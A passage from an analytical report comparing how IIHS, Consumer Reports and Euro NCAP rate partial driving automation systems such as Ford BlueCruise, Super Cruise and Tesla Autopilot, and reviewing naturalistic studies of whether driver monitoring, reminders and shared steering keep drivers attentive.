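| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | M | A | M | G | G | G | A | 45 | Marginal |
| General Motors Super Cruise | P | G | G | P | A | P | G | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | P | A | M | G | G | G | G | 50 | Poor |
| BMW | M | P | A | G | P | G | A | 65 | Poor |
| Ford hands-on system | A | G | M | G | G | G | P | 70 | Poor |
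| Ford BlueCruise | A | G | M | G | M | G | P | 73 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz | M | P | A | G | G | G | P | 100 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | P | A | A | P | P | P | P | 110 | Poor |
| Lexus hands-on system | P | P | P | G | G | G | M | 120 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | P | P | M | G | G | G | P | 125 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | P | P | A | G | P | P | P | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis hands-on system | P | P | P | G | G | G | P | 140 | Poor |
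| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | P | P | P | G | M | G | P | 143 | Poor |

Nissan offered two systems on the Ariya. IIHS rated the hands-on system with Navi-link marginal and the hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 poor, one point short of marginal. Another system rated poor had 143 demerits, so the overall ratings are of little use for comparing the 11 poor systems.

Eight of the 11 systems were rated poor for safety features, but that decided the overall rating only for Ford's two. If both had been rated good in that category, BlueCruise, which Consumer Reports ranked first, would have had 23 demerits and an acceptable overall rating. Ford's hands-on system would have had 20 demerits, fewer than Lexus's Teammate. Both Ford systems had the best driver monitoring in the test. They reacted immediately when the camera or the driver's face was covered, and failed only to detect that the driver's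 hands were busy.

IIHS argues that because partial automation has little proven benefit, drivers should be able to use it only with features that do work. But the protocol doesn't explain why a poor rating in this category deducts 50 points when a poor rating for driver monitoring deducts 30. Most drivers leave AEB on anyway. Mueller cites a 2023 check of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships that found it on in 93%. Suppose the other 7% of drivers are otherwise typical and AEB halves rear-end crashes. Forcing AEB on whenever the assistance system is running would then prevent about 7% of the rear-end crashes that happen with the system engaged. Requiring seat belts adds to that benefit, but the total is not obviously greater than the benefit of good driver monitoring. The large penalty makes more sense as a way to push carmakers to fix something easy.

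In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), Harkey stressed how many of the problems were easy to fix. He said that at least one system did well in each category and that some fixes might need only a software update. "Did well" is a little generous for driver monitoring, where no system was rated better than acceptable. But a car that combined the best result in each category would have only five demerits, comfortably within the range for a good rating.

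Mueller reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurers' claims research body, found larger reductions in insurance claims for cars with better IIHS ratings for front crash prevention. She cites no such check of the safeguard ratings. It would be hard to do with the 2024 results, because the only system rated acceptable was on a small number of Lexus LS hybrids.

### How the carmakers replied

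Claims Journal reported that General Motors described Super Cruise as "an enhancement to the driving experience" rather than a safety feature. IIHS agrees, but this does little to rebut a marginal rating, because a convenience feature that lets drivers stop paying attention can still cause crashes.

Mercedes-Benz said it took the findings seriously and correctly noted that the ratings do not assess how well the systems perform, as IIHS had said two years earlier. Nissan said it was evaluating the results, and Toyota said it considers third-party tests when it works on safety. Tesla did not reply.

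BMW already sold a more sophisticated system in some US models than the one IIHS tested. Genesis said its GV80, due that spring, would be its first car with a camera to monitor the driver's face and eyes during assisted driving. Genesis's poor driver monitoring rating would therefore soon be out of date for the GV80 but still valid for the G90s already on the road.

### When software overtakes a rating

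Tesla's ratings were out of date when IIHS published them. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, according to CBT News' *ntsb faults ford bluecruise*, but IIHS had tested an earlier software version, 2023.7.10. Harkey said IIHS would test the updated system, but IIHS does not appear to have published a new rating since.

The recall may not have changed Autopilot's overall rating. If the update had raised the system from poor to good for both attention reminders and safety features, its total would have fallen from 130 to 50, which is still poor even though the system would have been much better.

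Ford could raise BlueCruise's rating from poor to acceptable by making the changes needed to pass all six safety feature tests, without changing how the system monitors drivers or steers. Two of those tests check that the system works only with AEB switched on, which the NTSB recommended in 2026 for BlueCruise in new vehicles. An update could also weaken a safeguard, for example by delaying an alert, and the published rating would stay the same until somebody repeated the test.

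IIHS installs the latest software available for each car and records the version, but its public table gives a version number only for the two Tesla systems. The ratings apply only to the specific models tested. Owners of other makes can check the model and year, but not whether an update has replaced the software that IIHS rated.

New ratings would solve much of this problem, but IIHS does not appear to have issued any in 2025 or 2026, and the newest cars with a rating are 2024 models. In February 2026, *Test protocols and technical information* still listed the original March 2024 version of the safeguards protocol as current, although IIHS had since revised several of its crash test protocols. In June 2026, *Future test programs and supplemental information* had drafts for whiplash tests and commercial vehicles, among others, but none for partial automation. The December 2026 version of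 Mueller's overview says the ratings began in 2024 and mentions no second round.

The requirements may be changing. IIHS says in the list it publishes with the ratings that a good system must not work above 80 mph, but the 2024 protocol has no test for this. Systems tested against a new speed rule would not be fully comparable with the first 14.

Carmakers also have less reason to improve these ratings than other ratings, because these don't count towards IIHS's main awards. The 2026–27 Tesla Model Y won the highest award for its results in crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). IIHS plans to add technology that curbs risky driving to the award criteria, starting with systems that warn the driver or slow the car when it exceeds the speed limit.

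## Whether different tests agree about the same systems

If the scores measured a single quality, safety, independent testers should rank the same systems in roughly the same order. Their labels could still differ, because each programme sets its own thresholds.

### Road tests that count mistakes

Motoring organisations and magazines also test these systems, often by driving them in ordinary traffic and recording problems. AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020) covers five cars: a BMW X7, a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, a Ford Edge, a Kia Telluride and a Subaru Outback. AAA drove each car about 800 miles, from Los Angeles to San Francisco on Highway 101 and back on Interstate 5. The cars travelled at the same time but several miles apart, and six drivers swapped between them. Drivers pressed one of four buttons to record each problem as leaving the lane, erratic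 positioning within it, failing to slow or stop, or anything else.

The drivers recorded 521 events, about one every eight miles, and 73% involved lane keeping. Most were probably not close calls. Of the BMW's 85 events, 56 were for weaving or driving well off-centre, 13 for leaving the lane and only one for failing to slow or stop. The number of events per mile therefore mostly reflects how neatly a car steers, and is a poor estimate of how often it makes a dangerous mistake.

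Super Cruise had far fewer lane-keeping events than the other systems, which fits Consumer Reports' score of 8 out of 10 for Cadillac's capability that year. But AAA's drivers worried that it switched off with little or no warning. It also works only on mapped highways, so if it was unavailable on parts of Highway 101, some of its advantage came from being used on easier stretches of road.

AAA also tested three of the cars on a closed course. The Cadillac and Ford systems would not engage there. A dummy car stood half in the lane, as if it had broken down, and each test car approached it three times at about 30 mph while the driver did nothing to avoid it.

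| Car | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW X7 | Hit at 29 mph | Hit at 25 mph | Stopped in time |
| Kia Telluride | Hit at 23 mph | Hit at 27 mph | Hit at 29 mph |
| Subaru Outback | Stopped in time | Stopped in time | Hit at 14 mph |

The cars hit the dummy in six of the nine runs. But in simulated stop-and-go traffic, they made no contact in 27 runs, even when the car ahead braked hard. The owner's manuals warned of limitations like the one in the broken-down car test, so AAA concluded that the systems generally performed as it expected from the manuals.

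The BMW hit the dummy at nearly full speed on its first run and stopped in time on its third, though the road and obstacle were the same. Three runs are too few to rank cars that vary this much. The Subaru hit the dummy in one of its three runs and the Kia in all three, but if the two had been equally likely to hit it, four hits in six runs would split this unevenly 40% of the time. AAA warned against strictly comparing the road results, because its drivers differed in what they counted as an event and in how long they waited before intervening.

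The choice of route also affects what a road test measures. Edmunds' *We Tested the Best Hands-Free Driving Systems and Picked a Winner* compared Tesla, Cadillac, BMW and Ford systems in Los Angeles rush hour, where cars cut in constantly and speeds are low. In November 2026, McNamara took seven cars around a 37-mile British route for Auto Express's *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*. The route included various roads besides motorways. On a mixed route, a system that works only on motorways is off for part of the test and can't make mistakes there. This would give it an advantage over a system that works everywhere if the test counted errors, but a disadvantage if it scored usefulness.

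What Car?'s *Which car has the best self-driving tech?* tested cars on a track. Only four got through its S-bend at all three speeds, and the Tesla Model Y did best, although it ran wide at the two higher speeds. The BMW iX3 and Ford Kuga managed speeds of up to 62 mph. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020) also reports good steering through an S-bend, and gives the car all 35 points for steering because it stayed centred at up to 120 km/h (75 mph). Yet Euro NCAP graded the Model 3 Moderate, while advertiser.ie's *BMW iX3 tops latest Euro NCAP Highway Assist test* reports a grade of Very Good for the iX3. The testers broadly agree about Tesla's steering, but Euro NCAP's grade depends on much more than steering.

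### Seven systems in three programmes

The table below compares results for seven systems. Euro NCAP's nearest results for Ford and Nissan are for their simpler systems, Co-Pilot360 in *Ford Mustang Mach-E* (2021) and ProPILOT Assist in *Nissan Ariya* (2023). The i5's total comes from the percentages in *Euro NCAP grades 5 cars for assisted driving* (2024). Consumer Reports gives each brand's system one score, although cars within a brand can differ. The years in the last column are those of the grades. The table includes Tesla's software versions, which are especially important because Tesla updates its software often.

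| System | Consumer Reports, 2022–23 | IIHS, 2024 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | 84 (1st) | Poor, 73 demerits: 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E | Good, 152: Mach-E with Co-Pilot360, 2021 |
| General Motors Super Cruise | 75 (2nd) | Marginal, 46: 2023–24 GMC Sierra | – |
| Mercedes-Benz | 72 (3rd) | Poor, 100: 2022–23 C-Class | Very Good: C-Class, 2024 |
| BMW | 69 (4th) | Poor, 65: 2023–24 X1 | Very Good, 166: i5, 2024 |
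| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 63 (6th) | Poor, 50: 2023–24 Ariya | Very Good: Ariya with ProPILOT Assist, 2023 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 61 (8th) | Poor, 130: 2021–23 Model 3, software 2023.7.10 | Moderate, 131.5: Model 3, software 2020.36.10, 2020; Moderate, 124: Model S, 2025 |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 53 (15th=) | Poor, 125: 2022–24 S90 | Good: EC40, 2024; Moderate: EX30, 2025 |

Euro NCAP and IIHS rank the systems in much the same order but label them very differently. Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Nissan are Very Good at Euro NCAP and poor at IIHS. Most of this apparent conflict comes from where each programme sets its thresholds, since IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor. From fewest to most demerits, the IIHS order is Nissan, BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. Euro NCAP graded the Nissan, BMW and Mercedes-Benz above the Ford, and gave its lowest grade in this group to the Teslas and one of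 the Volvos. The only clear reversal is between Ford and Mercedes-Benz.

The tests disagree more about Mercedes-Benz. The C-Class scored 85% for assistance competence, according to *Euro NCAP grades 5 cars for assisted driving*. That score is the lower of the car's assistance and engagement marks, so its engagement mark must have been at least 85 out of 100. But Consumer Reports gave Mercedes-Benz only 5 out of 10 for engagement, and IIHS rated the C-Class poor for attention reminders.

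The results differ partly because driver monitoring counts for only a quarter of Euro NCAP's engagement mark. If the 2024 rules divided the points as the 2020 and 2026 rules do, a car with full marks for its name, advertising, instructions, display and shared steering needed only 10 of the 25 monitoring points to reach 85. The cars may also have had different equipment, because Euro NCAP tests cars with every assisted driving option fitted. When the driver stopped responding, the C-Class Euro NCAP tested moved to the hard shoulder before stopping, but Consumer Reports found that the Mercedes-Benz system stopped in its lane.

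Consumer Reports and IIHS agree less well on how the systems rank. The seven systems form 21 pairs, and the two programmes order 14 of them the same way. A random ranking would match on at least 14 pairs about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the two programmes measure the same thing.

Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP can also be compared, because in autumn 2020 both published results for eight of the same brands, although usually for different models. Euro NCAP (2020) graded Audi, Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars Very Good, a Ford Good, and cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Volkswagen Moderate. Consumer Reports had scored the three Very Good brands between 44 and 48, and Volvo, Nissan and Volkswagen between 39 and 41, so both programmes rated the first three brands above the other three. They disagreed about where Ford and Tesla ranked. Consumer Reports gave Ford 52, above the three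 brands that Euro NCAP graded higher. It gave Tesla 57, the highest score of the eight, while Euro NCAP gave Tesla the lowest grade any of them received.

The marks for the Model 3 show why. Euro NCAP gave it 91.7 for vehicle assistance, 36.5 for driver engagement and 95 for safety backup. Only the lower of the first two marks counts towards the total, so the car scored 131.5, which is slightly below the 135 that Tough and colleagues list but still Moderate. If Euro NCAP had averaged the first two marks instead, the total would have been 159, one point short of Very Good. Euro NCAP uses the Moderate grade both for systems that perform well only in easier situations and for unbalanced ones with a good safety backup, so the Tesla shared a grade with cars that had quite different weaknesses.

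Some apparent disagreements are between ratings of different systems sold under the same name. Volvo's Pilot Assist earned a Good in one car and a Moderate in another. The Polestar 2, whose system Consumer Reports scores together with Volvo's, went from Moderate to Good after a software update improved its steering, according to Thatcham Research's *Latest Euro NCAP gradings*. Consumer Reports praised BMW's use of a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road when the car has stopped in traffic, for up to 30 seconds, but IIHS rated the BMW X1 poor for resuming after a stop. This is probably because BMW sold a more sophisticated system in some models than in the X1.

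### Why BlueCruise came first at Consumer Reports and was rated poor by IIHS

BlueCruise is the sharpest conflict in the table, but the two programmes agree about it fairly well wherever they assess the same thing:

| Subject | Consumer Reports | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and alerting the driver | 9 out of 10 for engagement, the highest mark | Monitoring acceptable, the joint best; reminders good |
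| Shared steering | Part of the same 9 | Good |
| Unresponsive driver | 6 out of 10 | Marginal |
| Steering and speed control | 9 out of 10 | Not rated |
| Seat belt, AEB and lane departure requirements | Not in its five categories | Poor, 50 demerits |

The testers even seem to have seen the same behaviour when the driver doesn't respond. The 6 mph crawl that Consumer Reports criticised would meet IIHS's requirement to slow down but not its requirement to call for help. That fits a marginal rating. Euro NCAP had recorded almost the same speed, about 10 km/h, in the Mach-E with Co-Pilot360.

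The ratings conflict because of the categories in the last two rows. Capability is the largest part of the Consumer Reports total but does not count toward the IIHS rating. Consumer Reports has no equivalent of the safety features category, which decided BlueCruise's IIHS rating.

The safety features category matters more here. Removing it for all seven systems gives this order: Ford 23, General Motors 46, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan 50, BMW 55, Volvo 75 and Tesla 80. Consumer Reports has nearly the same order, but puts BMW above Nissan, Tesla above Volvo and Mercedes-Benz clearly ahead of Nissan. The two programmes now rank 18 of the 21 pairs the same way instead of 14, although IIHS still gives no credit for how well a car drives. Consumer Reports didn't test for safety features, which is a good reason to drop the category. But seven systems is a small sample, and dropping whatever disagrees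 will always improve agreement.

Both results are valid, and which one matters more depends on the driver. Someone who always wears a seat belt and never switches off AEB or lane departure warning gains little from a car that requires them, so BlueCruise's 50 demerits for safety features are mostly irrelevant to that driver's own risk. The demerits matter more to IIHS, which aims to reduce harm among all drivers, including careless ones.

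The disagreement over Super Cruise is harder to resolve. It concerns what the camera does, so changing the weights would not remove it. Consumer Reports gave the system 8 for engagement and reported that, unlike some rivals, it does not work with its camera covered. IIHS rated its driver monitoring poor, most likely because it failed a test with the camera or the driver's face covered. Both findings could be correct if the GMC Sierra that IIHS tested reacted too late to meet the time limit, or if the two organisations tested different versions of the system.

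### Consumer Reports' marks under Euro NCAP's rule

Applying Euro NCAP's rule of taking the lower of two scores to Consumer Reports' 2022–23 capability and engagement marks shows how much of the difference between the two programmes comes from the scoring formula.

No system scored higher for engagement than for capability, so the lower mark is always the engagement mark. Each capability mark is worth about 4.5 points in the estimated weights, so a system loses about 4.5 points for every mark by which its capability exceeds its engagement. With 9 for capability and 3 for engagement, Tesla loses about 27 points and drops from 61 to 34.

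| System | Capability | Engagement | Published total | Total with lower mark | New rank of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | 9 | 9 | 84 | 84 | 1 |
| General Motors Super Cruise | 8 | 8 | 75 | 75 | 2 |
| BMW | 9 | 6 | 69 | 56 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 5 | 72 | 50 | 4= |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 8 | 5 | 63 | 50 | 4= |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 7 | 5 | 58 | 49 | 6 |
| Toyota/Lexus | 9 | 4 | 65 | 43 | 11 |
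| Volvo/Polestar | 7 | 4 | 53 | 40 | 14 |
| Rivian | 8 | 3 | 59 | 37 | 16 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 9 | 3 | 61 | 34 | 17 |

Ford and General Motors keep all their points. The gap between second and third place grows from three points to about 19, because every other system scores higher on driving than on supervising the driver. Tesla falls from eighth to last, behind Hyundai's original system, which had been last by six points. Tesla's last place doesn't depend much on the estimated weights. If the published marks are exact, Tesla comes last whenever capability counts for more than 35% of the total.

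The rule also brings Consumer Reports' order closer to the full IIHS order. Four of the 21 pairs are now reversed, down from seven, and three of those four involve Ford. Part of the closer agreement follows from the rule itself, because it replaces a mark for capability, which IIHS does not rate, with a mark for engagement, which covers much of what IIHS does rate.

Applying the same formula to both programmes makes their results for Mercedes-Benz look further apart, because the two had given very different engagement marks. Under that formula, Consumer Reports' score for the brand falls by more than 20 points, while Euro NCAP grades the C-Class Very Good.

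### What the testers agree on

Tesla's combination of good driving and weak driver supervision is the most consistent result across the tests. Consumer Reports gave Autopilot 9 for capability and 3 for engagement in both of its large tests. Euro NCAP tested a different car on another continent and gave almost the same marks on a different scale, 91.7 and 36.5. That car had an interior camera, but Tesla did not use it to monitor the driver. IIHS later rated Autopilot poor for driver monitoring, attention reminders and shared steering, and Euro NCAP repeated many of its earlier objections in 2025. Software updates had changed Autopilot by then, but apparently not enough to fix these weaknesses.

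The programmes also agree that a camera monitors drivers better than a sensor that checks only for hands on the wheel. Euro NCAP now gives most of its monitoring points for detecting distraction rather than for detecting hands on the wheel. Hand checks miss drivers who hold the wheel but look elsewhere, and they can also raise false alarms. The BMW X7 often warned AAA's drivers to hold the wheel when they were already holding it.

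Having a camera doesn't guarantee a good rating, though. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 has a camera that drivers can turn off, and IIHS rated the system poor for driver monitoring.

The programmes agree less about what a system should be allowed to do. A Tesla that has stopped in traffic can move off again by itself. Euro NCAP listed this among the features of an adaptive cruise control system that it gave 40 points out of 40. Consumer Reports called it potentially unsafe without adequate driver monitoring, and IIHS rated Autopilot poor for it. Of the three programmes, only Consumer Reports gives credit for keeping a system off unsuitable roads. More precise testing would not settle these disputes, because they are about which behaviour is safer on the road.

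Agreement between tests with similar criteria doesn't show that their scores reflect real-world safety. All three programmes reward a car for detecting that the driver has looked away, so they will tend to favour the same cameras whether or not those cameras prevent crashes. If drivers learn to keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else, all three will overrate the same cars.

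## Whether the scored safeguards keep drivers attentive

Consumer Reports, Euro NCAP and IIHS all reward driver monitoring, timely warnings and shared steering because they expect these features to keep drivers watching the road. If they are right, a high score could predict fewer of the crashes that an attentive driver would prevent. The best evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which cameras inside the car record drivers on everyday trips. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs one such programme, the Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, and IIHS has worked with MIT to follow drivers of Tesla and Volvo cars for weeks at a time.

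### What drivers do when they switch the system on

MIT's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* used recordings of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. When they switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. These changes were immediate, so slowly growing boredom can't explain them. Some drivers may have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to pick up a phone, so Autopilot may not have caused all of the extra glancing.

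*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. According to *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022), which reviews this research, the average glance grew by only 0.3 seconds, but the proportion lasting more than two seconds rose by 425%, making these long glances about five times as common.

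Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). That figure is for driving in general, and a two-second glance may be less dangerous in a car that is holding its lane and distance. But if the figure is roughly right for assisted driving, the test programmes allow drivers to look away for too long. BlueCruise, which got Consumer Reports' highest mark for engagement, first warns the driver after about five seconds, and IIHS gives its best rating for reminders to cars that take up to ten seconds. A camera could meet either standard without responding to a three-second glance. Euro NCAP deals with this better because it now also gives points for detecting repeated short glances.

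Not every study finds that drivers pay less attention. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* also describes one that found no significant change in the average glance away from the road. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both functions on, and their non-driving tasks "were not related to feature use". The sample is far larger than MIT's 16 owners, so the finding deserves considerable weight, but four weeks with a borrowed car may be too short for habits to form.

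### How Tesla drivers adapted to reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored them only by sensing force on the steering wheel. Its first reminder was a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing, the car added audible alerts, usually after about 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

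| Tesla drivers | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers triggered 26% more first reminders but let 64% fewer of them escalate. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, most went to drivers with both hands off. Combining the table's rows shows that reminders that began with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended, and in 3% of cases they stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body.

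The effect on where drivers looked is less clear. In the seconds around first reminders, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. But the share spent looking at the central screen fell by 8 points, so the share spent looking at the road probably barely changed.

The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% in the ten seconds before the silent reminder to 56% during it, mainly because they turned to the screen to read it. This is good evidence for Euro NCAP's practice of awarding points for displays in the driver's line of sight, and for the IIHS requirement that alerts not be only visual.

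Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, nine in the first week and one in the last. Lockouts may be an effective deterrent, as Mueller and colleagues conclude, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly shows how one unusually inattentive person adapted.

Escalating warnings clearly changed what these drivers did, but the drivers learned to satisfy the sensor. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who are taught that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. The researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder and had no comparison group driving without reminders, so they could not tell whether the reminders made drivers more or less attentive over whole trips. IIHS also acknowledges that the effect on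 safety is hard to measure. Several short lapses are probably safer than one long one, but at some point they become so frequent that the attention between them adds little safety.

### Volvo drivers with their hands on the wheel

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared assisted with unassisted driving. They lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded how much of the time each person was eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that needed eyes and hands. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The analysis covered about 8,600 miles of highway driving.

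| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B, after the first | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C, after both | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first half of the month, and more distracted in the second half. This fits the idea that people relax as they get used to a system, but both groups used Pilot Assist very little, and the 24.7% for group B comes from just over half an hour of driving. Weighted by hours over the whole month, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%. According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were distracted more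 often with Pilot Assist, but for groups A and B that is true only of the second half of the month.

Most of the evidence comes from Group C, whose drivers used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours. They were distracted for about a third of that time, roughly twice as much as when they drove unassisted, but had both hands off the wheel for only about 2% of it. They almost always kept hold of the wheel, the one rule the car could enforce, but this did not keep them attentive. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies for giving little credit to wheel sensors, as Euro NCAP now does.

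Group C also had the best version of the car. The first update kept the lane centering working in more places. The second made the warnings escalate, with a red symbol and pulsing tones. According to Volvo, the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centering cut out. Two of the safeguards that the programmes score, reminders and shared steering, had therefore improved, but drivers were more distracted than at any earlier point.

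The study offers no sign that better reminders helped, but it doesn't show that the improvements backfired either. Reagan and colleagues had recruited group C for its heavy highway driving and had stressed the system's benefits when training these drivers, who were also somewhat more distracted than the others when driving unassisted. The researchers could not separate these influences from the effect of the software.

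### Cameras and hands-free driving

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of cameras and wheel sensors, even in 2025 or 2026. Such a study would give similar drivers the same model of car, some with a camera and others with a wheel sensor, and compare how long they look away, how fast they react and how often they nearly crash. The evidence for cameras, on which much of Ford's and General Motors' lead at Consumer Reports depends, is therefore indirect.

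Fourteen other drivers in MIT's programme each had a Cadillac CT6 with the hands-free Super Cruise system for a month. Over 5,514 miles, Super Cruise handed back control 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. In the ten seconds before each handover, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time but looked at the road ahead 80% of the time.

The Tesla drivers' figure before a reminder was almost as good, at 77%, though it includes glances at mirrors and side windows. We can't tell from the two figures whether the camera made a difference, because they were measured in different situations. The Tesla figure comes from moments when the driver had just failed the wheel sensor's check, while Super Cruise often handed back control because of something on the road, such as a construction zone.

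The Cadillac drivers did react more slowly when driving hands-free, taking 2.4 seconds to start steering with both hands off the wheel, compared with 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on it. At 70 mph, the car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver takes over, which makes the delay less dangerous. Drivers also looked at the instrument panel much more after the handover, and their attention took about six seconds to begin returning to the road.

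Surveys suggest that a camera does not make owners cautious. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* covers about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving unassisted. Carrier Management reported that, in the same survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Super Cruise and Autopilot were the two systems that locked out drivers who ignored warnings.

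People who want to do other things while driving may choose a hands-free car, so complacency among owners of these cars doesn't show that cameras and lockouts cause it. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 drivers in which some who preferred hands-free lane centering said it would give them more opportunity to do other things. A camera may well make such drivers more attentive than they would be without one, even if they remain less attentive than the average Nissan owner.

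### The survey behind the case for shared steering

The main evidence for shared steering is *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,260 owners. The researchers showed each owner videos of a car of the same make as theirs driving on an interstate with its system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, a pickup with a trailer drove close to the lane line as the car passed it. In the third, the pickup first swerved in and out of its lane. After each video, they asked, "How many hands would you have on the wheel in this situation?"

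IIHS publicised the finding that owners of systems with shared steering were 40% less likely to answer "no hands" in the second scene and 48% less likely in the third. In the clear-road scene, the difference was 3% and not statistically significant. The percentages behind these figures are small:

| Answer | Nissan (shared) | Ford (shared) | Tesla (not shared) | General Motors (not shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
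| No hands, clear road | 4% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| No hands, pickup on the line | 4% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| No hands, swerving pickup | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Usually or always drives with both hands off | 33% | 33% | 30% | 30% |

A 48% reduction here means a fall from about 10% of owners to 5%. The pattern holds between similar products. Among hands-free systems, Ford does better than General Motors in the two risky scenes, and among systems that require hands on the wheel, Nissan does better than Tesla. But the owners are different people who chose different cars, and the researchers could adjust for only some of those differences.

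Answers like these are weaker evidence than recordings, as the last row of the table shows. About a third of owners said they usually or always drive with both hands off the wheel, but no more than 11% of any group said they would do so on a clear, easy road. Some must have given the answer they thought was right. Respondents had also just seen the pickup in the video, whereas a driver reading a message on a real road would first have to notice it. The survey can't show whether shared steering makes drivers more likely to do so.

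Most owners in all four groups also believed that their lane centering stayed on while they steered, although this was true only of the Fords and Nissans. Mueller and colleagues suggest that shared steering influences drivers without their realising it. This is possible, since a driver can feel the wheel without knowing how the software works, but the result would be the same if these cars attracted different kinds of buyers.

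### Whether good steering makes drivers less watchful

These findings are also relevant to the objection that systems with high capability scores could be less safe, because drivers relax when a system drives well. According to Mueller and colleagues, Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP take the opposing view that a reliable system makes fewer mistakes and is easier to predict.

Consumer Reports found that the smooth steering of the Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla systems makes drivers confident that the systems are highly capable. In the 2024 survey, owners who thought the system steered better than they did were more likely to want to let it steer. The abstract of the Volvo study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that group C became distracted so early because it drove so much on roads where Pilot Assist works well.

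In the Volvo study, however, group B also had the improved lane centering, and its drivers were distracted only 7.4% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, little more than group A. Better steering alone evidently did not produce group C's behaviour. The other studies mostly compare driving with a system to driving without one, so they can't show whether drivers pay less attention with a better system than with a mediocre one.

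Even if better steering makes drivers less attentive, the system that steers better could still be safer. Suppose that better steering doubled the share of mistakes that drivers fail to correct, which is about how much distraction rose in group C. Other things being equal, the system would still crash less often if it made fewer than half as many dangerous mistakes. Consumer Reports' tests are too short to show whether a system that scores 9 for capability makes fewer than half as many as one that scores 7.

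The usual reply to the objection is that good monitoring can restore the attention that good steering takes away. The Tesla study partly supports this, because drivers responded to warnings and learned to respond before the warnings escalated. But the study also shows that monitoring restores only the behaviour it measures. A camera measures something closer to attention than a wheel sensor does, so the reply is more plausible for BlueCruise and Super Cruise than for the version of Autopilot that IIHS and MIT studied.

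Mueller and colleagues propose shared steering as a way to satisfy both sides, since a driver who regularly has to steer can't easily mistake the car for a self-driving one. They acknowledge that most current systems merely allow the driver to steer, and that drivers have little to do on long straight roads.

### Drivers who look without noticing

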